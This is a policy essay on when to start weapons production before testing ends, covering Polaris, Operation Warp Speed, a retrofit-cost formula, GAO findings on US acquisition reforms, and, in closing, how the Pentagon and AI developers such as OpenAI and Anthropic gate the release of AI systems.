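The missile programmes also took precautions. Minuteman came from the Air Force organisation that had developed the Atlas, Thor and Titan missiles, and Foote describes how it managed overlap. The organisation paid for at least one alternative to each important technology that was still unproven. It tested small parts first, then subsystems, then whole missiles on the ground before flying them. Test parts came off the production line and had the same configuration as the final missile, so a successful test was evidence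 about the missile the factory would deliver. For the hardest problem, a nose cone that could survive the heat of re-entry, the engineers built a separate test rocket.

Foote compares these missiles with Snark and Navaho, two Air Force cruise missiles of the same period that he considers failures. All of them came from the same military requirement and were about equally complex. The cruise missile programmes went through the ordinary bureaucracy, had no alternatives for their riskiest subsystems and, in Foote's view, misapplied overlap. He concludes that the special organisation mattered more than the overlap itself. But the ballistic missiles also had higher priority and soon cost over a billion dollars a year, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of good management from that of money.

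The evidence for the four successes is thin. Glass took Pershing I from a 1970 report by the government panel that recommended a general rule against overlap, so the panel had no obvious reason to exaggerate the missile's success. The other three examples come from a 1977 Defense Science Board study, which favoured overlap. Glass writes that all four weapons entered service sooner than they would have with less overlap, but he has no slower plan to compare them with.

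A programme can also meet its deadline with a serious fault in the weapon. The Polaris warhead, the W47, failed a safety test just before the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958. Its designers could not test a thorough redesign, so they guarded against an accidental nuclear explosion with a wire inside the warhead, which a small motor was supposed to pull out before use. The wire tended to become brittle in storage and could jam or break, which would have made the warhead a dud. By 1966 an estimated three quarters of the improved model's warheads were defective. The warhead on a Polaris missile fired from a submarine in May 1962 did explode as planned, but technicians had modified it beforehand, so the test was weak evidence about the rest.

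Polaris may still have been worth fielding early, since the Soviet Union could not know which warheads would fail. Waiting would have helped with the warhead only if the designers could expect nuclear tests to resume. While nuclear testing was banned, delaying production would have held back the missile without revealing the fault.

### Operation Warp Speed: early production, later use

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, committed to production early but held back use. The government announced it in May 2020 and backed six vaccines based on three technologies. For most of them, it paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. In August 2020, for example, it agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. In contrast, it promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine, so Pfizer and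 its partner BioNTech bore the risk of making doses that nobody could use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether anyone could receive the doses outside a trial. It wanted evidence that a vaccine was at least 50 per cent effective, and at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half the participants. It authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Deliveries began within days because the companies had already made millions of doses.

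Some of the early spending produced nothing usable in the United States. The FDA never authorised the vaccines from AstraZeneca or from Sanofi and GSK, and it did not authorise Novavax's until July 2022. In early 2021, contamination at a factory in Baltimore ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine before they reached the public. These losses were small next to the cost of even a few more weeks of the pandemic. By backing several vaccines, the government also avoided depending on one that might fail.

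The trials did not find every problem. The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in February 2021. In April it recommended a pause after six of the nearly seven million recipients developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. A trial with tens of thousands of participants is very unlikely to reveal a side effect that rare. The FDA would have needed a far larger trial, or use by the public, to find it.

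Vaccines suit early production unusually well. A dose is cheap and can be stored in a freezer, and if it fails, the buyer loses at most roughly what it cost. A government would find it harder to discard 100 fighter jets, or to keep them out of service for months while tests continued.

### Why defence officials accept overlap

Besides urgency, the officials Birchler and colleagues interviewed mentioned the cost of letting a skilled workforce disperse. Birchler and colleagues cite a 2007 study of submarine designers by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that costs and delays grew most when the workforce fell below half of what the next peak would require.

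The need to keep skilled workers is a good reason to give them work, but it doesn't require mass-producing an untested weapon. Designers can build another prototype or improve an existing submarine. Factories have fewer alternatives, although a small order may be enough to keep their most skilled workers.

Waiting can also add risk through obsolescence, because a part may go out of production and its replacement may be less proven. A shorter schedule limits changes to the requirements, which can protect a sound design but makes useful corrections harder.

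Programmes sometimes accept overlap because planners misjudge the risk. They often assume that a drawing or component that arrives a day late will delay the product by only a day. Birchler and colleagues give the example of a shipyard that can deliver only when the water is free of ice. If material arrives a few days late and the builder misses the season's last open water, delivery can slip by two or three months.

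Estimates of such risks are often guesses. In a 1998 survey of 300 risk analysts in the US defence department and industry, also cited by Birchler and colleagues, 44 per cent of risk ranges were intuitive judgements, and 38 per cent of cost risk analysts had no training in the subject. The survey is old, but it is a reason to set out the assumptions behind an early order so that others can challenge them.

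### A simple rule for deciding whether to wait

A short formula can show which assumptions matter. Suppose a weapon may have one flaw that engineers can repair, and the remaining tests may find it. Let

- p be the chance that the flaw exists
- d be the chance that the tests find it if it exists
- n be the number of units the factory would build before the tests end
- r be the cost of retrofitting one unit
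- B be the benefit of earlier delivery, expressed in money.

If production starts early and the tests find the flaw, the government has to retrofit n units. If it waits, engineers can correct the design before the factory builds any. Waiting is therefore better when

p × d × n × r > B

The left side is the expected retrofit cost that waiting avoids. It includes d because, if the tests miss the flaw, the factory builds faulty units on either schedule and waiting saves nothing. The formula leaves out the cost of redesigning the weapon, which is assumed to be the same in both cases.

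Take an air force that is thinking of ordering 200 aircraft before the tests end. All the numbers are invented. The chance of a flaw is 0.6, the tests are certain to find it, each retrofit costs $15 million and early delivery is worth $1.5 billion. The avoidable cost is

0.6 × 1 × 200 × $15 million = $1.8 billion

This is more than $1.5 billion, so the air force should wait. If the benefit stayed the same for a smaller order, the break-even quantity would be

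$1.5 billion ÷ (0.6 × 1 × $15 million) ≈ 167 aircraft

Now suppose the tests have only a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The avoidable cost falls to $0.9 billion, and waiting for the tests no longer pays. The aircraft is still no safer to buy, so the air force might do better to design a more demanding test. With the other numbers unchanged, a test would need about an 83 per cent chance of finding the flaw to be worth the wait.

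The answer also depends heavily on p. If the test is certain to find the flaw, the air force should wait when p is above 0.5 and go ahead when it is below. An optimist who estimates p at 0.4 and a pessimist who estimates it at 0.6 would make opposite decisions, though both estimates might be guesses.

The air force may also be unable to afford a retrofit even when the expected cost is acceptable. At p = 0.4 the expected retrofit cost is $1.2 billion, which favours the early order, but the air force would pay either nothing or $3 billion. The $3 billion might fall due within a few annual budgets, as happened on a smaller scale with the F-35.

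### What is earlier delivery worth?

B is the hardest number to estimate. The economist F. M. Scherer, who has studied how to set the pace of development projects since the early 1960s, argues in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) that a finished project normally yields benefits over time, so a delay forfeits the benefits it would have produced in the meantime. He would choose the completion date that maximizes discounted benefits minus discounted development costs. The larger the benefits, the more it makes sense to spend on finishing sooner.

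In the invented example, B could be the benefit of getting an aircraft fleet worth $750 million a year two years sooner. If the tests are certain to find the flaw, waiting avoids $1.8 billion, or 2.4 years of that benefit. Ignoring discounting, the air force should then wait for a test that delays the fleet by two years but not for one that delays it by three. Officials can also ask anyone who calls a weapon urgent what the armed forces could do in those two years that they otherwise could not.

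The benefit also depends on how many units arrive early. The first aircraft might replace ones that can barely fly, while the last might join squadrons that already have good equipment. The early order should therefore stop growing when one more unit would add less benefit than its expected retrofit cost, p × d × r, which is $9 million in the example with the reliable test.

Suppose early delivery is worth $16 million for each of the first 50 aircraft, $10 million for each of the next 50 and $2 million for each of the last 100. The total is still $1.5 billion.

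| Aircraft ordered early | Benefit of early delivery ($ million) | Expected retrofit cost ($ million) | Net gain over waiting ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 800 | 450 | 350 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 900 | 400 |
| 200 | 1,500 | 1,800 | −300 |

Ordering 100 aircraft early is better than ordering all 200 or waiting. With the weaker test, ordering all 200 would also beat waiting, but ordering 100 would still be best. The net gain is $850 million for 100 aircraft and $600 million for 200.

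This supports the idea behind low-rate production, but it suggests a different way to set the quantity. US law bases the quantity mainly on the needs of testing and the factory. Under the formula, an urgent need could justify a larger order, and a high chance of an expensive flaw would call for a smaller one.

### Other ways to buy time or information

An official often has more choices than producing now or waiting. In the 1962 book that introduced his approach, Scherer and M. J. Peck described three ways to speed up development: assign more people, start each step before the previous one has yielded all its information, or pursue several solutions at once. Each normally costs more. But General Schriever, who ran the ballistic missile programme, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the fastest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer's account partly supports this view, because staff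 and facilities have to be paid for longer on a very slow project, so speeding it up can, up to a point, also make it cheaper.

Parallel development means pursuing several solutions at once. According to the economist Richard Nelson's RAND study *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the case for it is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, does not know which design is best and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the cost of the whole system.

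Scherer retells the example from Nelson's better-known 1961 article. An air force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 per cent chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is a difficult one and needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds one prototype, the expected cost is

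10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million

If it builds two at once, the chance that both are difficult falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is then

20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million

The second prototype saves more than it costs because it makes an expensive final stage less likely. It also shortens the expected time from 58 months to 50.8 months.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper, sequential plan, which is to build one prototype and start another only if the first disappoints. The table compares the plans, allowing up to three prototypes in the sequential plan. The last column adds $1 million for each month, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

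| Plan | Expected development cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building three at once is the best of these plans if a month is worth $1 million, and the sequential plan is best if a month is worth less than about $500,000. Scherer adds that working in sequence is more attractive when each attempt teaches engineers something useful for the next.

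Building prototypes in parallel gives the government more information before it commits to one design, so it can provide some of the speed that officials would otherwise seek from early production. In its summary of Nelson's study, RAND suggests that it may be worthwhile to develop several systems completely and test them all before awarding the production contract. But several prototypes do not help if officials then ignore what remains untested. The F-35, for example, came from a prototype competition but entered production before the production design had flown.

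The United States carried parallel development into production when it built the atomic bomb. According to Scherer, officials first supported five ways of making the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Their view of which was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing a single method early could easily have been wrong. Operation Warp Speed took the same approach, paying for several vaccines at once. In both cases the government could afford to waste most of the money if doing so produced one solution sooner.

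Economists who study sequential investment treat a project as a series of stages at which the investor can continue, stop or wait for more information. An investor who makes a commitment that is hard to reverse gives up the chance to stop, which has value. The formula for retrofits leaves out this value because it assumes that the government will buy the weapon whatever the test results.

The air force in the invented example could include it. Suppose each aircraft costs $80 million, and there is a separate 5 per cent chance that the tests show it cannot do its job at all. By waiting, the air force would avoid an expected loss of

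0.05 × 200 × $80 million = $0.8 billion

Adding this to the $0.9 billion of avoidable retrofits under the weaker test gives about $1.7 billion. Waiting is now better than ordering all 200 early, even though the tests would probably find no fatal flaw. DIVAD is a real example of a fatal flaw, since no repair made the 146 guns worth keeping.

Researchers who study overlapping product development mainly advise overlapping two steps within a project when information from the earlier step settles quickly, or when a late change causes little rework in the later one. As an example of a change that can cause rework, Birchler and colleagues describe a ship's combat system, where a more powerful computer may also need extra space and cooling, which can force engineers to redesign other parts of the ship.

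Airliner manufacturers in the 1970s typically used the first three to five aircraft for flight tests while many more were already on the production line. They accepted that some changes would come late, but they limited the technical risk and tried to find problems earlier with full-size models and ground tests. A programme can also deliberately leave a gap between the first unit and the next ones, so the factory can include corrections before it builds many more.

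### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a flawed weapon is useful until someone repairs it. If the flaw makes the weapon useless, early delivery brings a benefit only when there is no flaw. In the example, the chance of that is 40 per cent, so B falls from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion. Waiting then pays even with the weaker test, because that test avoids $0.9 billion of retrofits. An official who counts the full benefit of early delivery is assuming that the weapon will work.

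Some flaws cannot be fixed by a retrofit. Nobody can repair a contaminated vaccine dose, and replacing a weak structure deep inside a ship may cost almost as much as building a new ship. For these flaws, r should be the cost of replacing the unit plus the cost of disposing of the flawed one. Even that is too low if the armed forces have retired the older weapon and have nothing to use while they wait for the replacement.

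The formula also includes only costs that the buyer pays. A faulty weapon can kill its crew or people who had no say in the decision. The Polaris warhead exploded with the force of about 100 tons of TNT in a safety test meant to show that an accident would set off almost no nuclear reaction. A similar accident in port could have killed sailors and people living nearby, and a retrofit budget would not have included that harm. Officials could add an estimate of such harm to the cost of going ahead. Or they could make safety a condition of use, as the FDA did, and let the factory produce weapons but keep them in storage. Storage protects people from a defective weapon but removes most of the military benefit of producing early.

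Money already spent can change later decisions. The formula assumes that the government stops at the planned n and repairs whatever flaws the tests reveal. Once production has begun, managers and contractors have more reason to dispute a bad result, accept the flaw or keep the line running. The air force in the example expects to gain $400 million by ordering 100 aircraft early. If pressure to keep the factory busy raises the order to 200 before the tests end, the air force should expect to lose $300 million instead. The Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile exceeded its planned low-rate quantity by a much larger margin.

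An official who wants the benefit of a small early order therefore has to make the limit on its size hard to change. One way is to set the maximum quantity and the test results that would stop production before production starts, and to require someone outside the programme to approve any increase. That person could also review the estimates of p, d, r and B, because a manager who wants to start production can justify it by slightly changing any one of them.

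## Can weapons be delivered faster without immature technology?

Limiting an early order reduces the risk of buying faulty weapons, but soldiers still wait for the rest. Critics of the US system say the wait is now so long that a weapon may be obsolete when it arrives. Many of them want programmes to leave unready technology out of the first version, deliver that version quickly and improve it later.

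### Twelve years to a first capability

The 12-year average that GAO published in July 2026 is partly a forecast. According to GAO, the 43 major programmes that had reached initial operational capability took 11 years on average. Another 17 had not reached it and were expected to take more than 12. The forecast will probably get worse, because it leaves out six programmes, most of them badly delayed, that have no new delivery date. Eight more have postponed earlier steps, such as operational testing, without postponing delivery by a similar amount.

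GAO blames "linear" development, in which a programme fixes its requirements, cost and schedule before design begins and then works towards them for years. If the threat changes meanwhile, the programme can meet every requirement and still deliver an obsolete weapon. But the long average does not show that gates cause the delay, because programmes also blamed immature technology, software faults and poor test results. A strict gate at the start would have kept some of the immature technology out.

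The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was supposed to replace the ground system that controls GPS satellites. By GAO's count, it had taken over 13 years and more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancelling it in late 2025. The Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled it on 17 April 2026, and gives a lower cost of about $6.27 billion up to that January. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* reported that OCX was ten years late when it was cancelled.

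Critics of linear development can point to the old control system, which the Space Force upgraded in small steps for ten years because OCX was late. It now plans to keep doing so. GAO also found in 2019 that the OCX program was not taking in user feedback, which left a growing list of unresolved problems.

But OCX also shows why a government needs a gate before a system enters use. The Space Force formally accepted OCX from the contractor, Raytheon, in July 2025, although some problems found in factory testing were unresolved. It then tested OCX with the satellites, other ground systems and users' equipment, and found faults that would have put existing military and civilian GPS services at risk. The tests protected GPS users, but they came after the government had spent most of the money. The cancellation also means that satellites already in orbit cannot make full use of some of their most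 advanced features, according to GAO.

The M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a large gun for supporting infantry, spent over seven years in development before the Army cancelled it. The Army cited a 2025 directive to stop buying obsolete systems, whereas GAO attributes the cancellation to long delays caused by development problems. Both may be right. A faster process would help if the vehicle simply arrived too late, but not if the Army had asked for the wrong one. Cancellation cut the programme's planned cost by 62 per cent, before an estimated $65 million to end the contracts.

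### The middle tier pathway

Congress created the middle tier pathway in the fiscal 2016 defence authorisation act to get around such delays. It has two routes: rapid prototyping, which builds and demonstrates a prototype, and rapid fielding, which produces a system that needs little further development. Each effort should take no more than five years. Under the law, a middle tier effort is not a major defence acquisition programme, whatever it costs, so rules written for major programmes do not automatically apply. GAO reviewed 23 of the most expensive efforts, in which the department plans to invest at least $49 billion.

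The department's policy discourages immature technology but does not rule it out. A capability should be mature enough to prototype or field within five years, and the pathway is not for programmes that mainly develop technology. But programmes may use the pathway to mature a capability before moving to another route, and the policy sets no minimum readiness level.

Many programmes have therefore started with technology that was not ready. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, which it defines as level 6 or below (below level 6 for satellites). Some technologies were at level 3 or 4, meaning they had worked only in laboratory studies or as rough laboratory versions. Eight of the 18 programmes are still on the pathway, and seven of those still have immature technologies. Two hypersonic missile programmes, Conventional Prompt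 Strike and the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, have delayed leaving the pathway by at least a year.

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System shows that a fast route can also lead to early production of equipment soldiers cannot use. The programme, which used both middle tier routes, was meant to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets for close combat. In June 2026 GAO reported that the programme had not delivered an operational capability after eight years and three versions. The Army had produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, but they fell short of soldiers' needs. They will go into storage, although testers may use some. The Army now plans a new prototyping programme.

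GAO's main example of success is the F-15EX fighter. Its critical technologies were at level 7 or higher when it entered the rapid fielding route, and it reached full-rate production within five years. But it is an updated version of the F-15, which has been in service since the 1970s, so the Air Force already knew how the basic aircraft flew and how to maintain it. The programme would probably have been quicker than a hypersonic missile programme under any rules. Of the four programmes that have entered through rapid fielding since 2018, only one has fully moved into production.

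The comparison does not show how much time a maturity requirement would save, because programmes with mature technology tend to be easier in other ways, and GAO says only that some of them did better. GAO's measure of success also undervalues prototyping. If a prototype reveals within five years that an idea won't work, the department has learned something useful, even though soldiers receive nothing. This does not excuse a programme that promised a usable weapon in five years and is still maturing its parts.

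GAO acknowledges that programmes use the pathway this way partly because they have no other good way to mature technology and then move it quickly into a weapon. A rule against immature technology would not remove the work of maturing it. Suppose the new seeker for the anti-drone missile needs four more years to mature, and designing and building a missile around a working seeker takes another three.

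| Plan | First usable missile | Missile with new seeker | Official length of first programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the programme now and wait for the new seeker | Year 7 | Year 7 | 7 years |
| Mature the seeker separately, then start the programme | Year 7 | Year 7 | 3 years |
| Start now with an older seeker and add the new one later | Year 3 | Year 7 | 3 years |

The second plan makes the programme look four years faster, but soldiers don't get the missile any sooner. Its advantage is that the army won't have paid for a whole missile programme if the seeker fails. Only the third plan gives soldiers something earlier, and it requires an older seeker worth fielding. Some hypersonic weapons may have no useful first version without the new technology.

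### A first version, then improvements

GAO studied 14 leading companies, which it chose partly for their innovation and financial success. It reports that they plan from the start for a minimum viable product, the first version with enough capability to be worth fielding and improving.

In the process GAO describes, the product team starts with digital models and shows them to users, engineers and manufacturers to check that it has understood what users need. It then builds and tests physical or digital prototypes of the whole product. These steps often overlap, and the team repeats them as it learns more. Once the design meets the needs for a first version, the team stops changing the hardware and prepares for production. It can add functions later through software, and it saves immature technologies for a later version.

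At least every six months, the companies also review whether users still want each product, whether its definition and schedule still make sense, and whether it is still worth the money. If not, they change, pause or stop the product. They hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design of the first version.

This replaces one large decision, based mostly on forecasts, with a series of smaller ones based on results. Suppose an army plans to spend $1 billion developing a weapon, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its basic design cannot work. If the army commits the money at the start and discovers the flaw after spending $600 million, its expected waste is

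0.3 × $600 million = $180 million

If regular reviews and an early prototype reveal the flaw after $150 million has been spent, the expected waste is $45 million. Even if the extra prototypes and trials cost $60 million, the expected total is $105 million, well below $180 million.

The saving depends on a cheap test that can reveal the flaw. If the flaw shows up only in a nearly complete weapon, the army still spends $600 million before finding it, on top of the extra trials, and the expected cost rises to $240 million.

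Officials also have to be willing to stop a bad programme. A series of small approvals can add up to a large commitment, as Congress discovered with low-rate production in the 1980s. Programme managers have less incentive to stop than companies do, because a company that keeps funding a bad product loses its own money, while a manager who stops one may lose the budget.

Most weapon programmes do not work this way. Of the 48 programmes whose practices GAO assessed, 16 said they had or planned a minimum viable product that met all of GAO's criteria. Even on the middle tier pathway, 14 of 23 programmes had no plans for one. Almost all of the 48 said they collected or would collect user feedback, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved during development.

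### Where hardware gets in the way

A shipyard can't move an engine room as often as a software team can release a new version. Hardware also limits later software improvements. The F-35's Block 4 upgrades, for example, had to wait for a new processor.

The B-52 bomber shows how hard it can be to deliver hardware in stages, even with proven parts. The Air Force is fitting modified commercial engines to the aircraft, a 1950s design. Officials rejected iterative development because every system needed for safe flight has to work fully. Engineers testing the new design found that air flowed unevenly into the engines and had to redesign the inlet. The effort began on the middle tier pathway but left it before full development started. GAO expects it to take 14 years in all to deliver a first capability.

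The engineers could still repeat some work cheaply. To gain confidence in the new inlet, they used computer models that they checked against wind tunnel results. The programme plans to modify two test aircraft and fly them for 18 months before modifying the first production aircraft. Repeating work on models and test aircraft reduces the risk of committing to production, but the Air Force still has to decide when to start modifying the rest of the fleet.

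A separate programme is giving the B-52 a new radar, based on one that some fighters already use. Its unit cost rose by more than 15 per cent, and the start of low-rate production slipped by nearly 31 months. To limit the cost growth and delay, the Air Force dropped five of the 25 planned capabilities and called the result a minimum viable product. GAO objects that the Air Force had already signed a development contract for all 25, so it had spent time and money on features it then gave up. But the Air Force consulted users about the cuts, and officials say the radar already has the five capabilities, so a later programme could connect them to the aircraft. If so, the Air Force still arrived at a useful first version, but late and at a high cost.

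Officials plan to approve production of the radar after very little flight testing on the B-52 because they consider the design mature. GAO warns that this could lead to costly rework. The radar works on fighters, but that doesn't show it will work with the bomber's other systems.

### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

In November 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. The strategy argues that the acquisition system rewards compliance over results and that the defence industry has stagnated, shrinking from 51 main contractors after the Cold War to five. It says officials should accept more risk in order to field technology faster than US adversaries do.

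The strategy gives more power to a few officials called portfolio acquisition executives. Each oversees a group of related weapons and can change requirements, move money and make acquisition decisions within set limits. The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act put these posts into law. GAO reports that the act also requires the executives to use iterative development cycles and lets them change or end the development of a capability. The U.S. Air Force named its first five executives in January 2026, whose responsibilities include fighters, weapons and propulsion.

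Managing weapons in groups could help with a problem Walker described in 2000, that managers avoid bad news because it threatens their funding. An executive who can move money from a failing missile to a better one loses less by admitting the failure. The Department of War also wants managers to stay in their jobs longer, which would make it harder for them to leave a successor to deal with their early promises.

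Other parts of the strategy weaken outside checks. The strategy delegates approval of middle tier programmes to the lowest permissible level and replaces most of their advisory board meetings with a data system that flags problems. The department will look for ways to cut milestone and gate reviews, and it has already reduced central oversight of testing. The technical experts who certify weapons will answer to the programme leaders they support, and those leaders will rate their performance. That may settle disputes sooner, but it gives experts a reason not to delay their boss's programme.

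The strategy calls for rigorous assessments of technology and manufacturing throughout development, and for experiments with systems as close as possible to the real ones. But it uses readiness assessments to identify risks for managers to handle, and sets no score that a programme must reach before it can proceed. An official could receive an honest report that the seeker is at level 5 and still start the programme.

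The strategy's ideas are not new, according to *Department of War Acquisition Reform* (Schwartz, 2026), a commentary for a contractors' association. The act gives some of them more legal weight. GAO reports that, under the act, the defence secretary must now ensure that the acquisition system puts users' needs first and tests its choices through direct contact with users, experiments and iteration. In June 2026 GAO said it was too soon to see results.

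In July GAO recommended a stricter rule for programmes meant to deliver quickly and combine several technologies, under which they would start with only mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open later that month. Agreement alone is weak evidence of change, because the Pentagon has accepted many of GAO's earlier recommendations without fully carrying them out.

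The recommendation can fit with the plan to delegate approvals. A clear minimum level would let a junior official decide quickly, without several layers of review. But someone outside the programme would still have to check the scores, and the strategy reduces that kind of oversight. Separate development also needs its own money and staff. Under a January 2026 memorandum, the department's chief technology officer must align its innovation organisations so that new technology reaches soldiers faster. This could help if those organisations mature the technology.

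Besides the Army's looser procedure for releasing equipment, the department's changes since GAO's report include a September 2026 memorandum from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg. The memorandum deals mainly with accounting and pricing, but it also affects who pays when technology fails. It keeps fixed-price contracts as the default, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026). For research and development of major systems, it still allows contracts that reimburse a company's costs. This exception matters because a company developing unproven technology at a fixed price may lose heavily or demand a high price to cover the risk.

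MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting to Commercial Standards* reports that Feinberg also wants more advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once a company has developed it. If the government makes the promise conditional on test results, as it did with Pfizer's vaccine, the company bears the cost of failure and has a reason to leave out immature technology. However, Pfizer could also sell its vaccine to other countries, while a company developing a weapon may have only one possible customer.

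## What gates exist for AI systems today?

The US military buys AI as part of weapons and as general-purpose software, such as the language models behind office chatbots. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets, and testers must test them under realistic conditions. Commercial language models arrive with much less government review. The company that trained the model has usually decided, by its own standard, that it was safe to release.

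### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

Such a weapon normally needs two senior approvals. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, said that one comes before formal development starts at Milestone B and the other before fielding (Breaking Defense, 2023). Laboratory work and field experiments need neither. The directive therefore adds gates before formal development and before use, but none before volume production.

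Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers must be satisfied that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. They also need test evidence that the weapon works reliably under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. The directive sets no minimum reliability, so the reviewers decide how much is enough. If the weapon changes after initial operational testing, it must undergo further tests. This rule matters more for AI than for most equipment because a developer can replace the software many times a year.

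The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon, so a language model that summarises intelligence reports needs no senior review. It also excludes tools for attacking computer networks. Some armed systems are also exempt from this review, such as supervised defences that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised policy for keeping loopholes from the original. Its main example was that senior officials can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". It also noted that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review. This may be only because no qualifying weapon was far enough along in development to need it, since in 2023 Breaking Defense described even the most advanced autonomous weapon programmes as experimental. Either way, there is little public evidence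 of how strict the reviewers would be.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. According to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the department's instructions and manuals set requirements, while its guidebooks explain how to meet them. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is therefore advice, as is the guidebook on autonomous systems that followed in September 2025. The operational test office, which is responsible for the test requirements, issued the manual five months before Hegseth ordered the cuts there.

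### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a January memo from Hegseth. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the memo requires the department's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. The office must also report monthly on how fast the department's priority AI projects deploy their systems. Officials who refuse a request for data have seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

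The department has reasons for the target. A model can fall well behind its successors within a few months, and many military uses of a chatbot are no riskier than civilian ones. A month of public use also exposes some faults before soldiers depend on the model. But civilian users won't discover how a model handles a jammed data link or false reports planted by an enemy.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so a department following the target would have had it in use by 3 October. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added caveats to its safety evidence on 9 September and updated some of its tests on 22 September. The department would have seen those changes by its deadline, but not the results of a demanding test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which were published in December.

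Directive 3000.09 still applies under the 30-day target, so if a contractor puts a new language model into an autonomous weapon, the weapon still needs tests. The target matters most for general-purpose software, for which the department relies heavily on the developer's own gate.

### How a developer's gate works

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually start by testing a new model for a few dangerous abilities. OpenAI tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI development. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

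Safeguards work at several points. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second system that blocks those requests, or offer the riskiest functions only to customers it has checked. The developer can also encrypt the model's files so that thieves cannot use them, and monitor what the model does inside the company.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The second rule addresses the harm a dangerous model can do before release, for example if someone steals it or it attacks other systems during a test.

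These thresholds work in the opposite direction to the readiness scores for weapons. A high readiness score is a reason to proceed, so a manager in a hurry wants the tests to find as much ability as possible. An AI developer in a hurry benefits if the tests find little dangerous ability, because a high score brings extra work and delay. The model may then pass the gate simply because the tests were weak.

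OpenAI decides internally whether to release a model. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards the model needs, and top management decides. The framework doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that may get through, so the people who judge the evidence also decide how much is enough. They work for the company that earns money from the release.

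### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which has been in force since 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safeguard goals and regular reports assessing the risks from its models. It may still delay development if it has a significant lead over competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe serious.

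Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The argument is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models and the others will lose the chance to do safety research on them. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing models was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

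Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Another objection is that the new condition makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Immature tests are also a poor argument for dropping a gate, because a weapon buyer who cannot tell whether a missile works has a reason to wait.

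Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to dismiss. An army that delays its own missile keeps control of the programme, but a developer that pauses cannot stop others from releasing equally dangerous models. If a rival is only weeks behind, a pause by one company may do little to reduce the danger. This supports rules that bind all developers, and a pause might still help if several companies agreed to it.

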